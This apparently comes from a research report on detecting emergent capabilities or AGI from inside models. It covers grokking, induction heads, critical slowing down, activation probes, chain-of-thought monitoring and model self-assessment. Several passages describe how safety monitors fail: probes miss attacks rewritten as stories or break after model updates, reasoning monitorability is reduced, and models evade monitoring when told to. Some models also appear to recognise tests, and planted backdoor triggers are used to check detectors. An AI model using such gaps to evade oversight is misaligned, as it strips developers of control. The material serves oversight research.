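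Developers can sometimes predict a jump in ability between model sizes. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues took small models that performed at chance on a task and trained them further on examples of it. With this training, the jump appeared in smaller models, and more examples moved it to smaller models still. From this trend they could estimate the size at which a model would succeed without the extra training. On four standard benchmarks, they could in some cases predict success for models trained with up to four times as much computation. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so the method could give up to about a year's notice. The method works only for tasks that someone has already thought to test.

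### Internal changes that came before behaviour

Wei and Snell compared finished models of different sizes, but an alarm inside a laboratory would have to monitor one model over time. The classic example of a sudden change during training is grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly gets them right. Alethea Power and colleagues first described this after training a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on small sets of calculations.

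Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113, which is like addition on a clock face with 113 hours. They found that the network represented numbers as waves and combined them using trigonometric identities. They could then measure how much the network relied on this method at each point in training by deleting either the frequencies the method used or everything else. These progress measures changed gradually, well before accuracy on new sums jumped. However, they knew what to measure only because they had first studied a network that already had the ability.

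Researchers have found a similar sequence in language models. An induction head is a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. After "Marie Curie" appears once, the head makes "Curie" more likely to follow the next "Marie". Induction heads depend on a simpler component, a previous-token head, which attends to the word just before each word. Catherine Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads form within a short window of training, at the same time as the model's use of its context sharply improves.

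Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed this process in a language model with about three million parameters. For the first 900 steps, the model learned which word tends to follow which. It then learned common longer phrases until step 6,500. Previous-token heads formed over the next 2,000 steps, and induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000. But the heads that later formed the circuit began exchanging information before step 6,500 and before any measurable change in the model's output or in what those heads attended to.

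Hoogland and colleagues divided training into these stages using the *local learning coefficient*, which can be measured without knowing the mechanism. It describes how tightly the data constrain the model's parameters. The volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the current model's shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero, and λ is the coefficient. If a model has two parameters *u* and *v* and the loss is *u*² + *v*², both must stay near zero to keep the loss low, and λ is 1. If the loss is (*u* + *v*)², a rise in one can cancel a fall in the other, so all the settings along a line are equally good, and λ is ½.

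They placed the boundaries between stages where the estimated coefficient levelled off. This worked for dividing up a completed run, but it would make a doubtful alarm. The coefficient rose in some stages and fell in others, including the stage in which previous-token heads formed, so neither a rise nor a fall in itself indicates greater capability. They found no significant change in the model during the last of the five stages. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) estimated the coefficient across a family of larger models and found that it closely tracks how far a model can be compressed. This makes it a measure of complexity, which can change without the model gaining any new ability.

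Observing that one change came before another in a completed run does not yet show that the first can be used to forecast the second. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this by using the previous-token head as an alarm for induction. He trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed, and set the strength the head had to reach to trigger the alarm. The alarm went off before induction appeared in all 30 runs, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15% of training. An alarm based on the training loss put the runs in the right order equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it detected induction roughly as it appeared.

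Howe also trained 15 models that could not acquire the ability, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The alarm did not go off for any of them. He then designed an artificial language in which a previous-token head was useful for other reasons, and the alarm gave a false alarm on all ten models that could never learn induction. In the same language, an alarm that also required an early improvement in copying gave no false alarms and had a median lead of 1,900 steps.

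The number of steps between the alarm and the ability depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, more than doubled the gap. But the alarm came at a fairly stable fraction of the way to the ability, typically 84% across 80 runs. So after an alarm at step 5,000, the ability would be expected at about step 5,950. In a final test that Howe specified beforehand, the forecast range contained the true time in all five runs.

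These are unusually careful experiments, with failed predictions reported alongside successful ones, but they come from one independent researcher and concern one ability in very small models. Howe notes that in the largest systems, most abilities people worry about have no known precursor, and that a leading laboratory has one large training run, with no matching runs in which the ability was blocked.

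### Tests on larger models

Howe looked for the same sequence in published checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models. The precursor appeared before the copying ability in both. At one billion tokens of training, OLMo-2 had a previous-token head but no sign of the copying ability. This suggests the order isn't limited to toy models, though public checkpoints are too few and too far apart to test a forecast for each run.

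*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites two other cases. In one, a model developed attention patterns that follow grammar before its scores on a grammar benchmark improved. In the other, circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge had plateaued, and that knowledge then improved rapidly. The review also cautions that nobody has shown that the numerical findings about grokking carry over to large-scale training, which uses far more data and repeats it far fewer times.

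*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) looks for grokking in OLMoE, a seven-billion-parameter model that sends each input through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The paper compares the loss on training data with scores on related benchmarks in mathematics, coding, common sense and science at ten checkpoints. The scores rose well after the loss had settled, at different times for different groups of data. Meanwhile, the routes that similar inputs took through the experts grew more alike.

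Li and colleagues' two measures of routing correlated with benchmark accuracy at between 0.92 and 0.99 in absolute value, far more consistently than the training loss did. They present the measures as a way to monitor a model's progress with almost no extra computation. But they calculated the correlations only from checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Two quantities that both change steadily will correlate whichever one moves first, so the result is weak evidence on whether routing could have warned of the rise.

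A test on Pythia-1B has a similar limitation. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) identified which of the model's 144 components help it match brackets by disabling components and observing the effect. They then measured how sensitive the loss was to each component's parameters at all 154 published checkpoints. When this sensitivity changed, the component's importance to the task tended to change too, with a median correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation reflected a trend across the whole model, since pairing a component's sensitivity with the typical component's importance gave almost the same figure, 0.50.

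These changes were between the same pairs of checkpoints, so they give no lead time. The correlation between geometry and importance at the final checkpoint fell from 0.64 to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Ji and colleagues also found that the usual way of estimating the learning coefficient moves each weight in a model of this size by several times its magnitude, which changes the model's predictions. Earlier estimates for large models may therefore not describe the neighbourhood of the trained model.

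*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest reason to doubt that there will always be a long warning period. The study covered Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten seeds. On a repetition task, every model with at least 160 million parameters eventually succeeded, but at unpredictable times, and some smaller models never did. The probability of the right answer stayed very low, then jumped from one checkpoint to the next as the relevant attention patterns appeared.

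They copied those attention patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump, and this recovered most of the ability, so the other parts it needed had already formed. This fits with Howe's results if some parts form early and the last one forms at the jump. To give warning, an instrument would have to recognise the early parts. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so any warning shorter than that would have been missed.

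An excellent detector can still give little early warning. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested probes meant to predict when a language model would get stuck repeating itself. On the Mistral model they caught 99% of the failures, but the median first alarm came after the loop had begun. A loop is a fault in a single answer, not a new ability, but claims about early signs of an ability also need to be checked for whether the signs appear before the ability does.

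### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for a warning sign that doesn't depend on knowing the mechanism. As some systems approach a tipping point, they recover more and more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern called *critical slowing down*. Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed it in 2009 as a general early warning signal. According to *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026), researchers have since studied it in ecosystems, the climate and epileptic seizures.

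Let *x* be a system's distance from its resting state. Each time step leaves a fraction *a* of that distance and adds a random push with variance σ²:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *a* *x*ₜ + noise.

The variance of *x* is then σ²/(1 − *a*²), and its autocorrelation, the correlation between one value and the next, is *a*. Near the tipping point, *a* approaches 1, so both rise. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) derives the same pattern for a more general system.

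| *a* (the autocorrelation) | Variance of *x* | Steps for a disturbance to shrink to 37% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 σ² | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 σ² | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 50 σ² | 99.5 |

This works when the resting state gradually loses its stability. A system can also tip because of a random shock, or because conditions change too fast for it to keep up, and *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) notes that the slowing may then be weak or absent. Even when slowing occurs, it can go unseen. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) analyses a two-variable system in which one variable's autocorrelation levels off and gives no sign of the approaching change. Close to the tipping point, noise may tip the system before anyone has collected enough data to see a trend.

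Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings raised a different objection in 2012, about how researchers had tested these signals. Many studies looked back at systems known to have collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that tipped purely by chance, and examined only the ones that had tipped. The usual warning signs appeared too often, even though the systems were not approaching a threshold. A run of random pushes in the same direction can tip a system and also look like rising autocorrelation. Anyone who searches old training logs for warning signs before a known jump risks the same mistake.

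A training run meets some of the conditions for using critical slowing down and fails others.

| Condition | In a training run |
|---|---|
| Frequent measurements | Met. Developers can record the loss at every step. |
| A resting state that loses stability | Mostly failed. The weights keep moving, and a plateau in the loss is the nearest equivalent. |
| Slow change in otherwise steady conditions | Often failed. Developers change the learning rate and the data during training, which can alter the variance directly. |
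| A variable connected to the coming change | Unknown for most abilities. |
| Similar runs in which nothing happened | Met in small experiments, but not for the largest models. |

The average loss is an obvious but probably poor variable to watch. If an ability affects one token in 10,000, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1, the average falls by only 0.0004. Changes to the training method can cause larger errors. Howe's probe seemed to predict grokking 34,200 steps ahead, but it gave false alarms on new runs and turned out to be detecting mainly his own changes to the training.

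Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024), in *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, applied the idea of a critical point to AGI itself, but only in a simulation. They assumed that performance becomes erratic once an AI system passes a certain level of complexity, and built a detector for that point. The detector could find the threshold they had put into the simulation, but they measured no training runs, so the study doesn't show whether real systems have such a threshold.

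### From one skill to general intelligence

The best evidence for an internal precursor comes from narrow skills such as modular addition and copying, for which researchers could define success exactly, find the mechanism and retrain the model. General intelligence, by most of the definitions in the previous section, requires a system to reach a threshold across many abilities. A system could reach it through a slight improvement in its weakest ability, without any unusual internal change. Whether there would be a change to detect depends on how the system became general.

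General intelligence might arrive through one internal transition, the formation of a single mechanism that improves performance in every domain, such as a general method of learning from experience. Induction heads are a modest precedent, since one small circuit helps a model to use many kinds of text. An internal alarm would be most likely to work in this case. If Howe's ratio held for a model that reached general intelligence after 100 days of training, the precursor would appear on about day 84 and leave 16 days to respond. There is no evidence yet that the ratio extends that far, nobody knows what the precursor would be, and there are no earlier cases on which to calibrate the alarm.

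The results on larger models better fit a pattern of many small transitions. Baherwani and colleagues saw individual skills appear at random times, and Li and colleagues saw different subjects improve at different times. Many small jumps added together look like a smooth curve, which may be why a model's overall loss falls steadily while particular skills appear abruptly. An internal alarm would then need a separate precursor for each missing ability, including the last one. Testing often and counting the abilities still missing would probably be easier and could support a forecast. However, the final step might look no different inside the model from hundreds of earlier ones.

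A developer can also make a system more capable without changing its weights, by giving it tools, a lasting memory or more computation for each task. For example, a model that gets 95% of steps right has about a 0.6% chance of finishing a 100-step task. If its harness could recognise every mistake and allow one retry with the same chance of success, accuracy per step would rise to 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%, and the chance of finishing would rise to about 78%. A second retry would bring it to about 99%. Real checkers miss mistakes, and models often repeat their own, so the true gain would be smaller, but a large jump could still occur without retraining.

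Real systems have made gains of this kind. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness than with another. Earlier, Wei and colleagues reported that asking a model to write out its intermediate steps improved its answers to mathematical word problems. This helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, so those models had an ability that ordinary prompts did not bring out.

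Cheaper computation could have a similar effect. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if present trends continue. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They also consider how large collectives of AI agents could gain abilities that no single agent has. A collective could cross a threshold because somebody connected more copies of an existing model.

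If a model became generally intelligent because someone gave it a new tool, a longer memory or a bigger budget, its weights would stay the same, so monitoring the training run or comparing checkpoints would miss the change. The model's activations would still vary with what it was reading and doing, so instruments attached to the running system might detect something. The developer would have to repeat this check after every such change, and after release, customers would make many of the changes.

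## What can be read from inside a model without testing it

Google already reads the activations of running Gemini models to catch misuse, so engineers know a good deal about how to build such detectors. Detecting AGI this way is harder because developers can collect examples of misuse but not yet of AGI.

### How to build a monitor

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They took prompts that people had labelled harmful or harmless, ran each one through Gemini 2.5 Flash, and recorded the activations at one layer in the middle of the network, which gave a long list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). They then trained a small classifier to turn those numbers into a score, high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones.

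Last, they chose a threshold using labelled prompts that the probe had not seen in training. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so that ordinary users would almost never set it off. A developer more worried about missed events than false alarms would reverse those weights and get a lower threshold from the same probe.

To watch for AGI, a developer could run the same collection of ordinary text through every checkpoint, apply the probe without grading any answers, and leave the probe attached once people are using the model. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) proves that a fixed model's activations add no information to the input that produced them, since the same input always produces the same activations. If the reading changes while the text stays the same, the change must come from the model.

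*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* also gives a way to set a threshold from uneventful readings alone. Suppose a developer has 1,000 of them and will tolerate a false-positive rate of 1%. With the fifth-highest reading as the threshold, the developer can be about 97% confident of staying within that limit. The tenth-highest reading marks the top 1% of the sample, but with it as the threshold the true rate would exceed 1% nearly half the time, because the highest readings in any sample depend partly on luck.

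That calculation assumes that the readings are independent and that future ones will come from the same distribution. Checkpoints from a single training run break both assumptions, because each is a slightly altered copy of the one before and training keeps changing the model. The method also limits only the rate of false alarms, because uneventful readings can't show how many real events the alarm would catch.

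### What each source shows and costs

A probe takes little extra compute to run because the model computes its activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate that it uses less than one ten-thousandth of the compute a language model needs to process the same prompts. They got the lowest error by using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the error bars were wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that a probe and a language model together usually did better than either alone.

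Most of the work in building a probe is collecting labelled activations. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used roughly 160 hours of graphics-processor time on six open models, most of it to record activations. Training a probe then took under three minutes on an ordinary processor, and 160 labelled questions were enough for it to work well.

A probe measures one property chosen in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns, without labels, to split activations into a large dictionary of features, and researchers then look for the features that track what interests them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), for example, searched a dictionary of about 131,000 features for individual features that predict whether a question can be answered, and compared them with ordinary linear probes. Training such a dictionary takes a lot of computation,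 and researchers still have to work out what each feature means.

| Source | What it shows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, read by a probe | One property chosen beforehand | Labelled examples |
| Activations, split into features | Many properties, including some that nobody chose | Training the dictionary and interpreting the features |
| Activations, translated into single words | Concepts the model is disposed to mention | One matrix multiplication per layer |
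| Activations, translated into free text | Fuller descriptions, some of them made up | Far more computation than the single-word method |
| Written reasoning | The steps that the model writes down | A second model to read it, which can double the running cost |

### How probes cope with unfamiliar data

A probe can do well on prompts like those in its training set and fail on others. When Kramár and colleagues trained a simple linear probe on short prompts, it missed about 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. The probe averaged its score over all the tokens, so a brief harmful request barely changed the score of a prompt that also contained several code repositories. If 100 tokens score 10 each and another 99,900 score zero, the average is 0.01.

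The engineers fixed this with a probe that uses the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed only 3% of the long attacks, even though it was still trained only on short prompts. But it missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised by rewriting them as stories. The engineers could fix the failure on long attacks because they had examples of them to test the probe on.

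The most relevant probes for an AGI alarm predict whether a model will succeed at a task. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues recorded a model's activations after it read a question but before it began to answer. They trained a probe on trivia questions and measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random question the model gets right higher than a random one it gets wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

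The probe also worked on other factual subjects. On questions about which country a city is in, it beat the best method that did not use activations by 5 to 18 points out of 100, depending on the model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, it did little better than chance, and adding more trivia questions to the training set did not help. The models seem to represent knowing a fact differently from being able to work out an answer, so a probe for one can't be used to detect the other.

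*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) trained probes directly on mathematics and got better results there. It also tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort. From low to high effort, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so the model probably still encoded much of the information in a form that the linear probe could not extract. This is one model at three settings, but it gives some reason to doubt that a probe will keep working as the system improves.

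Their probes also predicted how hard people find a question (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) more accurately than how often the model would answer it correctly (0.40 to 0.64). So a developer trying to track a model's ability could easily end up tracking the difficulty of the text it was reading.

Probes can also fail when the model is updated. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, kept probes fixed while changing the models they monitored. Storing the weights at lower precision did little harm, but further training often made the probes unreliable. Probes for private information degraded most, while those that detect whether a model is refusing a request remained comparatively reliable.

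Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, show that a probe can raise many more false alarms after a model update even when its AUROC barely changes. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds two points to every score, the order stays the same, but more harmless prompts pass the threshold. They set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate and measured the rate again after 16 public model updates. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in their main comparisons.

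A developer can repair a misuse probe simply by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold. In the first group of updates, this brought the false-alarm rate back to its target every time. The repair works because a harmless prompt stays harmless whichever model processes it. An AGI alarm could not safely use the same repair, because general intelligence would be a property of the model itself. If the readings on the stored text rose because the new checkpoint was more capable, resetting the threshold would cancel the warning.

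### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read activations without choosing a property first. They studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. For each layer ℓ they measured how a small change in the activations *h*_ℓ would alter the final layer, at that token or later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand passages of text:

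*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ.

Multiplying a new activation by *J*_ℓ, and then by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next word, gives a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say. The model may never say them in that conversation. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens.

The list often includes steps that the model leaves out of its answer. When Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared on the list, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with the "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, these swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time. The words on the list therefore correspond to something the model uses to reach its answer.

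The list leaves out most of the model's activity. About 25 of these word components are active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. In one experiment, the model had to continue a passage and break the lines at the right width, which requires counting characters. It did this correctly, but no numbers appeared on the list, so the list didn't show a skill the model was using. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer. Changing them during the line-breaking task had no effect.

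Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active word components at each position to see which abilities depended on them. Scores on multiple-choice questions and on finding answers in a passage hardly changed, but scores on multi-step reasoning, analogies, translation and writing sonnets fell well below those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

These results bear on capability only indirectly. The lens lists the concepts a model is using, and "enzyme" could top that list both in a model that barely understands biochemistry and in one that could run a laboratory. The removal experiment suggests that a model without this shared store of concepts would be poor at flexible reasoning. But a base model that had only learned to predict text already had such a store, so its presence alone can't mark the onset of AGI. The store's growth might be worth tracking across checkpoints.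 Gurnee and colleagues don't know when in training it emerges, whether it emerges gradually, or how it changes with model size. They also don't claim that monitoring it would be enough to catch a misaligned plan, partly because a well-practised behaviour might bypass it, as counting characters did.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This record, called a *chain of thought*, is the easiest source for people to read. An abrupt change in it, such as a model starting to check and revise its own plans, might point to a new ability without a probe. But the record is useful only if the steps that matter appear in it. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues helped write a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

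OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well people could monitor the model's written reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting that Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, at most output lengths.

OpenAI added several qualifications in its safety overview, which is the company's account of its own model. The evidence that models like Astra could evade monitoring came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to try. The company had not seen the model conceal reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. It also said that keeping written reasoning readable was a core goal of its research.

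Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent its architecture set. They feared that other companies would copy the approach and take it further, until models' reasoning left nothing for people to read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

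An AGI alarm based on written reasoning could fail because the amount a model writes down can change separately from what it can do. Suppose a monitor counts how often the written reasoning contains a sound plan. If a new model plans better but writes less of the plan down, the count could fall as the ability rises. Developers would then have to rely more on activations, which may partly work. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the word components damaged mathematics less when the model wrote out its steps. This suggests that a model that writes less may have to do more of its reasoning in activations that the lens can read, though nobody has shown this for Astra.

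### The missing examples

All the probes described so far learned from positive examples, cases in which the property was present. The trivia probe shows exactly where these enter. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues averaged the activations for questions the model got right, μ₁, and for those it got wrong, μ₀. The difference between the two averages gives a direction,

*w* = μ₁ − μ₀,

and the probe scores a new activation *h* by how far it lies along that direction from the midpoint, μ:

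score = (*h* − μ) · *w* / |*w*|.

Activations from existing models could be used to calculate μ₀ for an AGI probe, assuming that none of those models is AGI, but there is no data for calculating μ₁. Collecting more of these activations would make μ₀ more precise but would still leave the probe's direction unknown.

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) used logs of many robot failures to train a probe that warns when a robot is about to fail. It labelled the last 20 steps before each failure as positive, and labelled steps more than 60 before a failure and all steps from successful runs as negative. It left out the ambiguous steps in between. Training a similar probe for AGI would require a collection of training runs that had reached it, with checkpoints saved from the weeks before. The first AGI would supply only one such run, and if people argued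 over it as they argued over Astra, they would not agree on how to label it.

Researchers could train a probe on weaker models instead. They might label early checkpoints "less capable" and later ones "more capable", find the direction in the activations that separates them, and issue a warning when a new model lies far enough along it. But later checkpoints also differ from earlier ones in many other ways, such as data and learning rate, and the probe could pick up any of these, as Howe's grokking probe did. Different models also arrange their activations differently, so a direction that tracks capability in one may not do so in another. And the results from GPT-OSS-20B suggest that a signal learned where a model is weak can fade as the model gets stronger.

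A developer could instead train a separate probe for each component skill, such as the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues list, and count how many skills had passed a threshold. This would avoid the impossible task of labelling examples of general intelligence, because each probe would need only ordinary labels for its own skill. The failure on GSM8K shows that these probes would need examples from every skill, and a skill that no model yet has would provide none. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose questions that their models got right some of the time, so that they had enough right and wrong answers to average. Even ten good probes would miss an ability that came from using the skills together over a long project if each skill looked the same as before.

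The last substitute, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, flags cases in which a model reaches its output by an unusual internal route, even if nobody understands the route. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists it as a possible way to monitor deployed systems without a full description of how they work. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), the detector only flags that something unusual is happening, and people then investigate with other tools. The method seems well suited to detecting AGI because it needs examples only of normal operation.

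Researchers usually check these detectors on anomalies they have planted themselves, such as a secret phrase that changes a model's behaviour. A planted trigger is a known, narrow fault, so finding it is weak evidence that a detector would notice a broad new ability. Even on artificial cases, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that detectors worked well on some tasks but that none worked across all the models and tasks they tested. They thought the technique might suit low-stakes uses but would probably need better detectors and evaluation for high-stakes ones.

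Novelty is also common during training, when every checkpoint differs from the last. Shire and Kim compared a check for any change in the distribution of a probe's scores with one that estimated the false-positive rate directly. The general check caught most of the damaging updates but also flagged nearly half of the harmless ones. The specific check caught 92% of the damaging updates and flagged only about 10% of the harmless ones. This was possible because its designers knew what kind of damage to look for, but designers of an AGI detector would not know which internal change signals AGI. A novelty detector would also miss general intelligence that arrived without any unusual internal change.

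### Abilities that the model has not used

Even a perfect probe detects only what the model is doing with its current input. A model used to correct Python code may also be able to negotiate a contract in Finnish, but its activations on the code may show no trace of that ability. Suppose one request in 100,000 calls for a particular ability, and the developer monitors 20,000 requests before deciding whether to release the model more widely. The chance that at least one of those requests calls for the ability is about 18%. Before any release, there may be very few requests to monitor.

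An unused ability is still somewhere in the model's weights, so a developer could in principle look for it there. But according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, current methods for splitting a network into features identify which features are active, not the mechanisms in the parameters that produce them. So a developer who wants to know whether a model can do something it has not yet done has to test it on that task.

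Active evaluation is most needed before a release and after any change to the model's tools, memory or budget, because past traffic is little guide to what the new combination can do. It is also the only practical source of labels for new probes, since labeling requires finding out which questions the model gets right. If a passive monitor raises an alarm, a test is the natural way to check whether the model has gained an ability or an update has only shifted the probe's scores.

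The monitor can run during the test. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens during safety evaluations, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared on the list, and suppressing the corresponding components could bring out harmful behaviour that the test had otherwise missed. Testers who saw such words would have a reason to doubt a reassuring result.

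## Whether a model can report its own new abilities

People can ask a model about abilities it has never used. To answer accurately, the model could draw on three kinds of self-knowledge: judging whether an answer it has already given is right, predicting whether it would succeed at a task it has not tried, or noticing that something inside it has changed. A student can often tell that a finished sum looks wrong without knowing beforehand which sums she will get wrong, and neither skill would help her notice that she had become better at mathematics overnight.

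An early warning depends mainly on whether a model can predict its own abilities and notice when they change, because by the time it can judge a finished answer, it has already used the ability.

### Judging answers and predicting success

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked language models how likely their answers were to be correct, and trained them to predict beforehand whether they would get a question right. The models could mostly do both, but their predictions were less reliable on kinds of question that the training had not covered.

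Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested both abilities on programming. To see how well models judge their own work, they gave ten models 499 tasks of fixing faults in real software. Each model estimated its chance of success after every step and again after submitting its solution. All ten were overconfident. Only four were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models quickly became more confident on tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail.

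The researchers asked each model to estimate its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had it attempt the tasks in separate runs. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though the Claude models improved as they became more capable. The researchers switched off extended reasoning for these tasks so that a model could not solve the problem in its hidden reasoning before giving an estimate. They left it on for some models in the longer software tasks, and those models did no better than the rest.

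Feedback helped some models, but mostly by making them more cautious. Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for a solved task and cost $1 for a failed one. They chose tasks so that the model could solve about half. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts and made a profit, but it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Both models chose sensibly given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

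More recent models are also overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing command-line tasks before starting them. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, by 38. On a harder set of tasks, these gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the models' predictions fell less than their success rates.

A model that constantly overstates its abilities would give poor warning of new ones. If it already answers yes when asked whether it could run a research laboratory, its answer won't change when it gains that ability.

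### Familiar tasks and the first task of a new kind

A model is *calibrated* if it succeeds at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Because calibration is measured as an average over many tasks, a model that makes predictions about 1,000 tasks can be close to calibrated overall even if it is badly wrong about ten that are the first of a new kind.

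| Tasks | Number | Predicted success rate | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and easy | 500 | 90% | 450 |
| Familiar and hard | 490 | 10% | 49 |
| First of a new kind | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| All | 1,000 | 50% | 508 |

The model predicted a success rate of 50% and achieved 50.8%. It also looks well calibrated on the 500 tasks it rated at 10%, where it succeeded 58 times instead of the expected 50, a difference that a perfectly calibrated model could easily show by chance. But its prediction was wrong by 80 percentage points on the ten new tasks, which are the ones that matter for an early warning. If it had instead predicted 90% on those tasks and solved one, its overall calibration would have looked just as good, and it would have raised a false alarm.

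Developers can correct a model's confidence on familiar tasks because they know how often it succeeds at them. A new kind of task has no past results, so the model has to judge its ability by the task's resemblance to others, which may be misleading. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of the task, were comparatively unreliable. It also found that good performance at predicting some facts in a dataset often did not carry over to another fact in it.

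Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, suggest where models' self-descriptions come from. They measured how twelve models behaved in nine evaluations and then asked each model to predict its own results. They scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. One evaluation measured how well the models did in different academic subjects:

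| What the prediction was based on | Correlation with the model's results |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.06 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the questions | 0.43 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.40 |
| The average of other models' measured results | 0.83 |

Asking the model about itself was hardly better than asking it about AI in general, and both were much worse than looking at how other models had done. Mostly the same subjects were hard for all the models, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to any one of them. There was little to know about one model that didn't also apply to the others, so this evaluation is a weak test of self-knowledge.

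Blandfort and Pawar think that models describe themselves using a general picture of AI assistants that they learned from text. This matters more for an early warning, because the first model with a new ability would differ from all the others in that respect. Much of the text would describe older systems, so a model that could suddenly carry out a month-long research project might answer that AI systems can't do this.

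### Noticing an internal change

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour could do so better than a different model that had the same information. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the model might have done this by simulating its own response, which does not require monitoring its internal state.

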